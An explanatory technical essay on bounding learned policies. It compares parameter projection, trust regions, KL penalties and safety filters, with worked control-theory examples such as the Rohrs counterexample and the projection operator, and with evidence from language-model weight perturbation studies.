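# Constraining Parameter Updates and Constraining Behaviour as Ways to Bound a Learned Policy

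## Where a limit on a learned policy can be placed

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. Control engineers call this a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from a system's current state to the input the system receives. A thermostat has a policy, and so does a chatbot, whose situation is the prompt and whose action is the reply. A policy is learned when a training procedure sets the numbers inside it, which are called parameters or weights. The number of parameters ranges from perhaps one in a thermostat to billions in a large language model.

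Training that raises a policy's score can also lead to unwanted behaviour, so developers put limits on the policy. In adaptive control, where a controller keeps tuning its parameters while it runs, engineers have for decades kept those parameters inside a fixed region. Developers of language models more often penalize the model for drifting away from the output probabilities it started with. In robotics, it is common to leave the policy alone and check each action before it reaches the motors. Where a limit acts in this process determines what it can guarantee, and in particular whether limiting the parameters also limits the behaviour.

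### One training step, from data to effect

Lambert's (2026) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the terms state, action and reward with the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward, the score that training tries to raise, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

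For simplicity, suppose that at 65°F the policy depends on a single parameter θ and switches the heater on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, "on" and "off" each have probability 0.5. The policy picks "on", the room warms to 68°F, and the reward is 1. The training procedure uses this data to estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the expected reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the estimate is the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action, which here is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. With a step size of 1, the procedure adds 0.5 to θ, which raises the probability of "on" at 65°F from 0.50 to 0.62. The policy samples its next action from the new probabilities, and the heater then warms the room or lets it cool.

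Other kinds of learning follow the same pattern but use an error instead of a reward. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares the update rules of the two fields. In their basic form, both rules subtract a multiple of the error's gradient from the parameters.

The policy's last action affects the temperature it meets next, so the policy and the system it acts on form a closed loop. An action can therefore break no rule when it is taken and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not yet crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. Schoellig and colleagues conclude that safety means finding sets of states from which the system can stay within its constraints for all future time.

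This picture fits some uses of language models better than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's preferences, Lambert notes that the prompts usually come from a fixed dataset and the reply does not determine the next prompt, so there is almost no feedback loop. A model that runs commands on a computer and reads the results does affect its own later inputs, as the thermostat does, and it has far more ways to change its surroundings.

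### Saying what counts as acceptable

Someone must also write a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable, because none of the above defines it. In control theory, a specification is typically an inequality that the state and action must satisfy at every moment, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance to an obstacle. A more lenient form, common in reinforcement learning, limits the expected total of some safety cost, which allows occasional violations as long as the average total stays within the limit.

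Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, a method for retraining policies safely, work with small grid worlds and can be stricter. They label a state-action pair unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. They define a policy as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. A policy that gives the safe action 90% probability and the unsafe one 10% meets this definition, because the definition assumes that the deployed system always takes the most probable action. If the system instead samples its actions from the same probabilities, it takes the unsafe action in that state 10% of the time.

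A chatbot's replies rarely have a specification this precise. Lambert describes RLHF as having emerged mainly for problems whose goals are hard to specify, and the learned reward that stands in for the goal is only an estimate of what people want.

### Four places for a limit

Each training step for the thermostat produces, in turn, an update, a parameter value, a set of output probabilities and an action. A limit can apply to any of these.

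A limit on the update might allow θ to change by at most 0.2. The step that would have added 0.5 then adds 0.2, and the probability of "on" ends at 0.55.

A limit on the parameters restricts where an update may end but not how large it may be. The designer chooses an admissible set, the values that training may reach, such as everything from −0.3 to 0.3. If an update carries θ to 0.5, the procedure then moves it to 0.3. This correction is a projection, which replaces a point outside a set with the nearest point inside. With two parameters, each confined to the range from −1 to 1, projection turns (1.4, 0.3) into (1, 0.3). Anisimov and colleagues use a box of this kind, so their projection clips each weight to its own range after every gradient step.

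Adaptive control often uses a gentler variant, described in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (2011), which defines an inner and an outer region for the parameters. While the parameters are in the inner region, the update goes through unchanged. Between the inner region and the outer edge, the algorithm subtracts part of any outward component of the update, and it subtracts more the closer the parameters are to the outer edge. It therefore enforces a limit on the parameters by changing the update.

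A limit on the output distribution applies to the probabilities, not to θ. If the probability of "on" starts at 0.5 and may change by at most 0.05, it can rise no higher than 0.55, whatever value of θ produces it.

Finally, a limit can apply to each individual action. Training is unconstrained, and a separate safety filter checks each action the policy proposes. For the thermostat, the filter might switch the heater off whenever the room is above 75°F. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes such a filter as a supervisor that monitors the controller and intervenes only when an action would endanger safety. Some filters then switch to a prepared fallback action. Others use projection again, replacing the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the safety condition. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes the same device for conversation. In its example, the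 filter would change an assistant's sentence so that it tells the user to take a microwave-safe bowl before the user picks the wrong one.

### Measuring a change in probabilities

With more than two actions, "how far the probabilities moved" needs a definition, and two are in common use. Suppose training changes a policy's action probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) computes it as half the sum of the absolute differences in the actions' probabilities. Here each action's probability changed by 0.4, so the total variation is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

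The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares the probabilities as ratios. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all actions, of P × ln(P/Q), and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Putting the new policy first gives

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Putting the old policy first gives

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

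The two results differ because the sum weights each ratio by the first distribution. With the new policy first, the divergence is large when the new policy often does something the old one almost never did, and with the old policy first, it is large when the new policy almost never does something the old one did often. The penalty in RLHF usually puts the new policy first, while Schulman and colleagues put the old one first. A limit of 0.4 nats would allow the move to 90/10 under one convention but not the other.

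A ceiling on KL divergence also limits total variation, because the square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, an inequality that Schulman and colleagues rely on. In the example, the squared total variation is 0.16, which is below both KL values, 0.368 and 0.511. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), on the training of current language models, notes that the inequality holds for either order of the two policies.

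A policy has a separate distribution over actions for every state, so a limit on its outputs must specify which states it covers. If the state is a temperature, for example, a small change in the distribution at 65°F doesn't imply a small change at 80°F. Schulman and colleagues start with the largest divergence between the old and new policies over all states. They find it impractical to impose a constraint at every state, so they limit the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits.

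### Steps and totals, hard and soft, training and use

Where a limit acts does not determine how far the policy can eventually go, because a limit can either stay fixed or move with the policy. The cap of 0.2 on each update is measured from the current θ, so θ can reach 2.2 after eleven updates, which makes the thermostat a 90/10 policy. The admissible set from −0.3 to 0.3 is fixed, so it keeps the probability of "on" between 0.43 and 0.57 however long training runs.

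Limits on outputs can also be set relative to either a moving or a fixed reference policy. A trust region limits how far the policy may move from its current version in one update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it as the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. After the update, the new policy becomes the current one, and the region moves with it. A KL penalty in RLHF penalizes divergence from a fixed reference policy, most often the model after instruction tuning. Lambert treats the two as separate kinds of regularization, and a training run can use both. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 include the penalty, although many training runs for reasoning models omit it.

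A hard constraint cannot be crossed, whereas a soft one adds a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. The RLHF objective uses a soft constraint, subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reference policy from the reward, where the developer chooses β. With β = 0.1, moving from the reference policy's 50/50 split between two responses to 90/10 adds a penalty of 0.037, so the move improves the objective if it raises the expected reward by more than that.

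Parameters can carry a soft constraint as well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a network to learn a new task without losing an old one, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. To the new task's error they added a penalty for each weight,

(λ/2) × F × (current value − old value)²,

in which λ sets how much the old task counts overall and F estimates how much this particular weight matters to it. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties the weight to its old value, stiffer where F is larger.

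The distinction between hard and soft constraints is less sharp than their definitions suggest. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex optimization problems, where every local optimum is a global one, a heavy enough penalty of the right form yields the same solution as a hard constraint, provided the constraint can be met. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this guarantee does not cover it. A limit defined as hard may also hold only approximately if the training procedure estimates the limited quantity from samples, as it does with the average KL divergence in a trust region.

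The remaining difference is when the limits apply. Limits on updates, parameters and output distributions apply only while the parameters are changing, so any lasting effect must be in the weights when training ends. A safety filter applies whenever the policy acts, for as long as someone keeps it running, and does not change the weights. Chat services commonly run such filters alongside the model to screen prompts and responses. In adaptive control the distinction mostly disappears, because the controller is still learning while the aircraft flies.

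### The main methods compared

Each method also requires something in advance, which for projection is the admissible set. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, recommends projection when the engineer already knows a region that contains the true parameters, and also to stop estimates from drifting when disturbances corrupt the data. For physical systems, such a region is often known. When it is not, Gaudio and colleagues observe, the algorithm's designer has to construct one. The weights of a neural network have no physical range from which to derive it. Anisimov and colleagues derive their admissible set from the labels on unsafe actions.

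| Method | What is limited | When | Hard or soft | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight projection | The values the parameters may take | After or during every update | Hard | An admissible set, from physical knowledge or from a specification |
| Parameter-distance penalty | The distance of the parameters from earlier values | Throughout training on the new task | Soft | The old parameters, and an importance weight for each, computed from the old task |
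| Trust region | The change in output probabilities from the current policy | At each update | Hard in form; in practice an average estimated from samples | States sampled from the current policy, and its probabilities there |
| KL penalty | The total departure of output probabilities from a reference policy | Throughout training | Soft | A stored copy of the reference policy, to score the outputs that the new policy generates |
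| Safety filter | The single action or output | Whenever the policy acts, chiefly in use | Usually hard | A test for unsafe actions and a safe alternative; in control, usually also a model of how the system responds |

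## The argument from bounded parameters to acceptable behaviour

The argument for limiting parameters is that every policy in the admissible set behaves acceptably and training cannot move the policy outside the set, so the trained policy behaves acceptably. This argument is valid, but its first premise rests on assumptions about the checks, the system and the specification. A controller with a single parameter is enough to illustrate them.

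### A safe range for one parameter

Let x be a quantity that a controller should hold near zero, such as a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. Left alone, the distance grows by 20% at each step. The controller adds an input u:

next x = 1.2x + u.

The policy u = −kx pushes x back towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero. Its only parameter is the gain, k. Substituting the policy gives next x = (1.2 − k)x. The distance shrinks whenever 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1. The closed loop is therefore stable, meaning that x returns to zero, for any k between 0.2 and 2.2.

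Suppose the specification requires that x, starting anywhere between −1 and 1, stay in that range and return to zero. An engineer might then choose 0.5 to 1.5 as the admissible set for k. At k = 0.5, each step leaves the car at 70% of its previous distance from the centre. At k = 1.5, each step takes it across the centre to 30% of that distance on the other side. Every gain in between reduces the distance by at least 30% per step. Training can therefore adjust k to increase any reward, and the car will stay in its lane as long as projection keeps k between 0.5 and 1.5.

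### Five premises

This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Every member of the set meets the specification in the situations that the designer checked.
2. Those situations cover what the policy will meet, including the situations that its own changed behaviour leads to.
3. The deployed system is the one that the designer assumed.
4. Every update really stays in the set.
5. The specification captures what matters.

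The set must also contain a useful policy. An admissible set containing only chatbots that refuse every request would satisfy a rule against harmful replies but be useless. In the lane example, let the cost be the sum of x² + u² over all steps, starting from x = 1. The best gain is about 0.79, with a cost of 1.95. An admissible set from 1.3 to 1.5 would also satisfy the specification, but its best gain has a cost of 2.72, which is 39% higher.

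Sometimes no safe set exists. If the designer knew only that the growth factor lay between 0.5 and 3, the gain would have to be above 2 to control the fastest growth and below 1.5 to control the slowest. No fixed gain can do both, so the controller would have to learn about the system while running.

### Checking every member of the set

With one gain, it is enough to check the two ends of the range, because 1.2 − k changes steadily in between. With more parameters, two policies can pass while a policy halfway between them fails. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give an example with three state variables, in which next x = x + u and u = −Kx. The gain K is now a 3×3 matrix. They compare two such matrices:

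- K₁ has the rows (1, 0, −10), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
- K₂ has the rows (1, −10, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1).

Either matrix brings any starting state to exactly zero within three steps, but their average multiplies the state by 5 every two steps. The table shows how the state changes from (1, 0, 0).

| Gain in use | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ throughout | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
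| K₂ throughout | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average of K₁ and K₂ throughout | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 2.5, 2.5) | (25, 0, 0) |
| K₁ and K₂ in turn | (0, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 10, 0) | (100, 0, 0) |

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Boxes and balls are convex, but the set of stabilizing gains here is not. Any box that contains both K₁ and K₂ also contains their average, which is not stabilizing, so a safe box must leave out at least one of them.

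The difficulty is common in control. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2024) note in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* that when a controller receives only some measurements instead of the full state, the set of stabilizing controllers can split into separate pieces. Training that takes small steps and never leaves one piece cannot reach a better controller in another.

A change of variables can restore convexity when the controller sees the full state. Mohammadi, Zare and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods*, write the gain as K = YX⁻¹, where X measures how far the state moves from zero over time. The matrices Y that correspond to stabilizing gains form a convex set. But computing X from Y requires the system's equations, so the change makes the argument depend more on premise 3.

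Even for a box, checking every member can be hard. The box of gains in the example above produces an interval matrix, in which each entry can lie anywhere in its own range. According to *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016), deciding whether every matrix in such a family is stable in continuous time is co-NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The problem stays hard when only the last row and column vary, and testing a special selection of corner matrices is not enough to decide it. Designers can use tests that never pass an unsafe set but reject some safe ones. Proof methods for neural networks make the same trade-off.

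### Situations that the check left out

Suppose the car's steering can supply an input of at most 0.5 in either direction. For starting distances up to 1, every gain from 0.5 to 1.5 still removes at least 30% of the distance per step, so a check on that range passes. If a gust of wind pushes the car to x = 3, even full steering only brings the next value to 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1. The value after that is 3.22, and the car never comes back. The same happens from any distance above 2.5, with every gain in the set.

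A policy's own actions can also lead it into unchecked situations. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. A small error takes it slightly off the expert's path, where it may copy less accurately, and the errors accumulate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple policies this error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations prevent this exponential growth, which supports the premise's emphasis on coverage. For policies that choose among discrete tokens, as language models do, the error grows at most polynomially.

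The argument has a third gap if the policy keeps learning while it acts. Checking K₁ and K₂ separately treats each as fixed. If the controller alternates between them, the state grows tenfold every two steps (last row of the table), because each gain enlarges the state left by the other. The lane example doesn't have this problem, since every admissible gain shrinks the distance at every step.

One remedy is to limit how often the policy may change. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) requires the system to use the same controller for at least τ steps. Apart from disturbances, each controller must keep the state after t steps below κρᵗ times its initial size, where κ allows for temporary growth and ρ is a decay rate below 1. The state then stays bounded if τ exceeds log κ / log(1/ρ). For K₁ and K₂, κ = 4,000 and ρ = 0.05 satisfy the condition and give a threshold of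 2.8, so three steps suffice, whereas holding each gain for only two steps can multiply the state by 100 every four steps.

In experiments reported in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), switching between individually stable control architectures caused instability when the average interval between switches fell below about 1.2 seconds, close to the predicted 1.3. The interval had to be longer when the controller received its information late. A language model avoids this problem if its weights stay fixed throughout a conversation, but not if they update during use.

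### A system other than the assumed one

If the car's true growth factor is 1.8 instead of 1.2, a gain of 0.5 makes next x = 1.3x, and the car leaves the lane. The stable gains for the true system run from 0.8 to 2.8, so the part of the admissible set below 0.8 is unsafe even though projection has worked perfectly. A designer who thought the factor could be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8 could choose the set from 0.9 to 1.5, which is safe for every factor in that range. If the factor is 1.2 after all, the lowest cost in this smaller set is only 2% above the overall minimum.

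Widening the range of one number gives limited protection, because the real system may differ from the model in structure. Engineers call the behaviour that the model omits "unmodelled dynamics", and the best-known counterexample in adaptive control, by Rohrs and colleagues, relies on it.

A safety filter built on the same wrong model also fails. One such filter uses the factor 1.2 to predict the next x and requires the prediction to stay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 it permits u = −0.2, because 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, but the true next value is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. If the filter keeps making the smallest correction that satisfies its prediction, x moves to 1.96, then 2.18, and approaches 2.5. Because the filter reacts to the measured state, its error stays bounded, unlike that of the fixed gain of 0.5, but the car still ends up far outside its limit.

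A deployed system's behaviour also depends on the software around the policy. For example, a policy that meets SAFEADAPT's definition of safety can still be unsafe if the system samples its actions. The software can also malfunction. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three infrastructure faults that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude model for about a month in 2025: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. Limiting how training changes the weights would not have prevented any of these faults.

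### Leaving the set, and satisfying the wrong rule

Projection protects the car only if it happens before the policy acts. If an update raises k from 1.4 to 2.3 and the controller steers once before the algorithm clips k to 1.5, that step multiplies the distance by −1.1. Operations after training can also move the weights. Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a small number of levels to save memory, and some average the weights of several models. The average of two points in a box stays in the box, but averaging can produce a point outside other safe sets, as it does with K₁ and K₂.

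A policy can also meet an incomplete specification and still behave unacceptably. With any gain above 1.2, the car satisfies the rule about distance but crosses the centre of the lane at every step, which passengers would object to. Stability alone can be an even weaker requirement. Under K₁, the state (0, 0, 1) becomes (10, 0, 0) before it returns to zero, which is unacceptable if a value of 10 would break the machine.

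### Distance between parameters and change in behaviour

Many admissible sets of parameters are defined by distance, for example by requiring every weight to stay within 0.5 of its original value. Such a set bounds behaviour only if policies with nearby parameters behave similarly, and parameter distance is a poor guide to how similarly two policies behave.

Large changes to a network's parameters can leave its behaviour unchanged. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that multiplying the weights going into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number does not change what the network computes. For example, in a network that computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), the weights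 (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are about 99 apart, but both return x for every positive input and 0 otherwise.

The same distance also permits very different changes in behaviour, even when two networks start as identical functions. If each weight may move by up to 0.5, the first network's output for a positive input x stays between 0.25x and 2.25x. The second network's output can range from about −49x to 51x, because w₁ is around 100 and w₂, which starts at 0.01, can move anywhere between −0.49 and 0.51.

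Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, have such symmetries too. Zhao and colleagues show that applying a suitable pair of matrix transformations to two of the attention mechanism's weight matrices leaves its output unchanged. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections also preserves a network's function.

Small changes can also have large effects. Changing the zero in the lower left corner of K₁ by more than 0.1 in either direction makes the closed loop unstable. But if the −1 just above it changes to −1,000, the state still reaches zero within three steps, though it may pass through much larger values on the way. K₁ and K₂ are about 14 apart, and both make the closed loop stable.

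Hardware faults provide a test on language models because they change stored weights at random. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduced one random bit flip per run, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, into three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. Averaged over the three models, flips in the weights lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks. The largest drop, from 42.4% to 37.4%, was on HumanEval, a code-writing test. Averages like these could result from many flips that do slight harm or a few that do great harm.

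In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) counted how often randomly flipping bits in a model's weights caused catastrophic failure. They tested each model in 1,000 runs, flipping each eligible bit with a probability of 0.03%, which amounts to hundreds of thousands or millions of bits per run. They counted a run as a failure if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, exceeded 100. Every undamaged model they tested had a perplexity below that level.

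| Model | Average number of flipped bits | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% |

In a separate test at the same flip rate, the much smaller OPT-125M failed in 26 of 500 runs. Liu and Chen traced representative failures to individual flips, some of which ruined the model on their own. In these cases, the damaged weights multiplied an unusually strong internal signal. Its magnitude was about 6, while neighbouring signals stayed within about 0.2, so the same weight error produced an output error about 30 times as large as it would have with a neighbouring signal. When they used gradients to choose the flips, 2 to 18 were enough to ruin each of eight undefended models.

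These models stored each weight as one of 256 levels between fixed limits known in advance, and a flip can only change one level to another. Every damaged model, including the ones that failed, would therefore have satisfied a constraint that kept each weight within those limits.

Liu and Chen's defence again shows that parameters and function can change separately. It rotates a layer's inputs and applies the opposite rotation to its weights. This spreads the strong signals over many weights but leaves the layer's function unchanged except for rounding. With this defence, none of the four models in the table failed in 1,000 runs.

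### How small a ball must be

One reply to these examples is that their parameter changes are too large. The outputs of ordinary neural networks change continuously with their weights, so if a policy meets its specification with room to spare, all policies close enough to it should meet it too. This is correct if the specification depends continuously on the weights. Calculating how close is close enough requires knowing the safety margin, which is how far the policy is from violating the specification, and the sensitivity, which is the most that margin can shrink per unit of parameter change. Dividing the margin by the sensitivity gives a safe radius.

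For the car at k = 1, the distance is multiplied by 0.2 per step. This multiplier must stay below 1 in absolute value, so the margin is 0.8. Changing k changes the multiplier by the same amount, so the sensitivity is 1 and the safe radius is also 0.8. If the true growth factor is 1.8, the multiplier at k = 1 is 0.8, the margin falls to 0.2, and only gains between 0.8 and 1.2 are certain to be safe. A ball therefore depends on an accurate model just as much as a box does.

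Fazel and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear systems. Their radius shrinks as the policy's cost rises, and the cost grows without limit as the policy approaches instability, so the cost takes the place of an explicit stability margin. The radius also depends on how strongly the input affects the system. With the cost used above and starting states of unit variance, their formula gives a radius of 0.1 for the car at k = 1, an eighth of the true distance to the nearest unstable gain. For K₁ it gives about 0.00004, whereas the instability described above begins at a change of 0.1. The guarantee is sound, but training confined to a ball that small could hardly change the policy.

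A well-tuned controller also may not have a comfortable stability margin. Zheng and colleagues recall the classical result that the optimal controller in linear quadratic Gaussian control, a standard method for noisy systems with incomplete measurements, has no guaranteed stability margin.

How sensitive a large language model is to a change in its weights depends heavily on the direction of the change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several models and measured their scores in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Up to a certain amount of noise, the scores barely changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Across the model's 7.6 billion weights, that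 is a Euclidean distance of about 870.

They then used gradients to find the most damaging direction and moved the weights along it by the same distances as before. All the measured abilities collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Training also follows gradients, so the results for random noise may not apply to it. Random perturbations estimate typical sensitivity, but the safe radius depends on the most sensitive direction, which random sampling is very unlikely to find among billions of dimensions.

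## Parameter projection in adaptive control

An admissible set can support a guarantee even if it contains some unsafe policies, as long as the update rule reliably moves the learned policy away from them. Adaptive control offers the clearest examples. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that the early work, in the 1950s, aimed at autopilots for high-performance aircraft. These aircraft fly in such varied conditions that a controller with constant gains might suit only a small range of those conditions.

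The MIT rule of 1958, an influential early update rule, moved each gain in the direction that reduced the squared tracking error. It could make the system unstable, especially when the gain adjustment lagged behind the error measurement. From the 1960s on, researchers instead derived update rules from stability proofs.

### Deriving an update rule from a stability proof

Take again a car that should stay in the centre of its lane, but let time run continuously. Its distance from the centre, x, changes at the rate

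dx/dt = ax + u,

and the controller steers with u = −kx. For a fixed gain k, x returns to zero if k is greater than a. The designer does not know a, so the controller has to find a large enough gain while driving.

Suppose the designer would like x to shrink at the rate dx/dt = −x. The ideal gain is then k* = a + 1, which is also unknown. Now consider the function

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ),

which combines the error in the car's position with the error in the gain. The designer chooses γ, a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function, and it works like a measure of energy: if V never increases, neither error can grow without limit. Its rate of change is

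dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)(dk/dt)/γ.

If the designer sets dk/dt = γx², the terms containing k cancel and leave

dV/dt = (a − k*)x² = −x².

V therefore never rises, so x and k both stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite. Since x changes at a bounded rate, it must approach zero. The controller does not need the value of k*, which appears only in the proof.

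For a = 1 and γ = 1, a car that starts at x = 1 with k = 0 follows a path on which x² + (k − 1)² equals 2. The gain is too small at first, so the car moves to 1.41 metres before it returns to the centre. The gain settles at 2.41, not the ideal value of 2. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good control does not require the gain to reach its ideal value. Learning that value requires persistent excitation, meaning signals that stay varied enough to reveal every unknown parameter.

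If the car has to follow a moving target x_m, the error is e = x − x_m and the update rule becomes dk/dt = γex. The same cancellation shows that e approaches zero.

This proof assumes that the equation for the car is exact, that steering acts in the expected direction, that the controller measures x perfectly and that nothing else pushes the car.

### How a small disturbance makes the gain drift

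Suppose a steady crosswind adds a constant d to dx/dt. The car now settles at a small offset from the centre, x = d/(k − a), instead of at zero. The update rule keeps adding γx² to the gain, so the gain never stops rising. If g stands for k − a, then dg/dt = γd²/g², and therefore

g³ = g₀³ + 3γd²t,

where g₀ is the starting value. The gain grows with the cube root of time and has no upper limit. Engineers call this parameter drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare it to the wind-up of an integrator, a component that keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove.

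With a = 1, γ = 1 and a crosswind of d = 0.1, the gain takes about nine hours to rise from 2.41 to 11. Over that time the car's offset shrinks from 7 centimetres to 1, so anyone watching only the tracking error would think the controller was improving.

In the model, the controller improves as its gain drifts upward, because the model allows any gain above a. But a real steering system responds with a delay. Engineers describe this delay with a transfer function, a ratio of polynomials in s, where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. Suppose the steering has the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229), so the wheels take about a quarter of a second to reach a commanded position. The closed loop is then stable only for gains between 1 and 26.2. Drift carries the gain past the upper limit after about six days with d = 0.1, or after an hour and a half with d = 1.

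### The Rohrs counterexample

By around 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable under ideal assumptions. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what happened when those assumptions failed slightly. The designer in their example believed that the controlled system, or plant, was 2/(s + 1), a simple first-order system. The real plant was

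2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller had to make this plant behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3) by tuning two gains, one on the measured output and one on the reference signal. In the sign convention used for the car, the output gain started at 0.65. The loop would be stable with that gain fixed anywhere between −0.5 and 17.0, so the starting value was safe.

Rohrs and colleagues then simulated the adaptive system with different inputs.

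| Reference signal | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | The error settles, but the gain drifts until the system is unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | The error settles for a long time, then the same drift ends in instability |

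The runs illustrate two mechanisms. At 16.1 radians per second, the neglected dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the oscillation. The update rule strengthens this effect over time by multiplying signals of the same frequency and adding up the results. In the first run, instability began while the parameters were still well inside the region where the linearized system is stable, so a constraint keeping them there would not have prevented its onset.

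The last two runs show drift. Rohrs and colleagues found that drift ends in instability however small the disturbance is, if the disturbance lasts long enough. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, which matches the d² in the formula for the car. Less damped dynamics leave less room for drift. When they replaced the second factor of the plant with 100/(s² + 8s + 100), the highest stable fixed gain fell from 17.0 to about 4.4, so a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t caused instability in about the same time as the larger one had.

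They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because every physical system has unmodelled high-frequency dynamics and is exposed to disturbances.

### What the projection operator adds to the proof

The projection operator limits drift by gradually weakening updates that push the gain outward, and it preserves the stability proof. Stopping the gain abruptly at a limit could also control drift, but it might invalidate the proof, which relies on an exact cancellation between the update rule and the error.

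For a single gain with an inner limit k₁ and an outer limit k₂, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, multiply an outward update by

(k₂² − k²)/(k₂² − k₁²)

whenever the gain lies between the two limits. With limits of 4 and 5, an outward update passes unchanged up to k = 4, shrinks to 53% of its size at k = 4.5 and vanishes at k = 5.

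With several parameters, a convex function f describes the region: f is negative or zero in the inner part and equals 1 at the outer edge. Let y be the direction of the update and Γ a matrix of adaptation speeds, so that the unmodified update is Γy. The gradient ∇f points outward. The operator, in the form given in *Adaptive Systems with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2012), is

Proj(θ, y) = Γy − f(θ) × Γ∇f (∇fᵀΓy)/(∇fᵀΓ∇f)

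if f(θ) > 0 and the update points outward, and Γy otherwise. At the outer edge, where f = 1, the subtracted term removes all outward movement.

The stability proof survives because of an inequality:

(θ − θ*)ᵀ(Γ⁻¹Proj(θ, y) − y) ≤ 0.

*Model Reference Adaptive Control of Systems with Gain Scheduled Reference Models* (2014) proves the inequality for any ideal parameter θ* in the inner region. If the operator does not change the update, the left side is zero. If it does, θ lies outside the inner region while θ* lies inside. Because f is convex, the vector from θ* to θ then has a component along the outward gradient. The operator subtracts an outward term from the update, so the product of this vector and the change in the update cannot be positive.

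The left side is the term that projection adds to dV/dt. In the undisturbed car example, dV/dt was −x², and with projection it is −x² or less. Projection therefore never increases dV/dt, and the original proof still holds.

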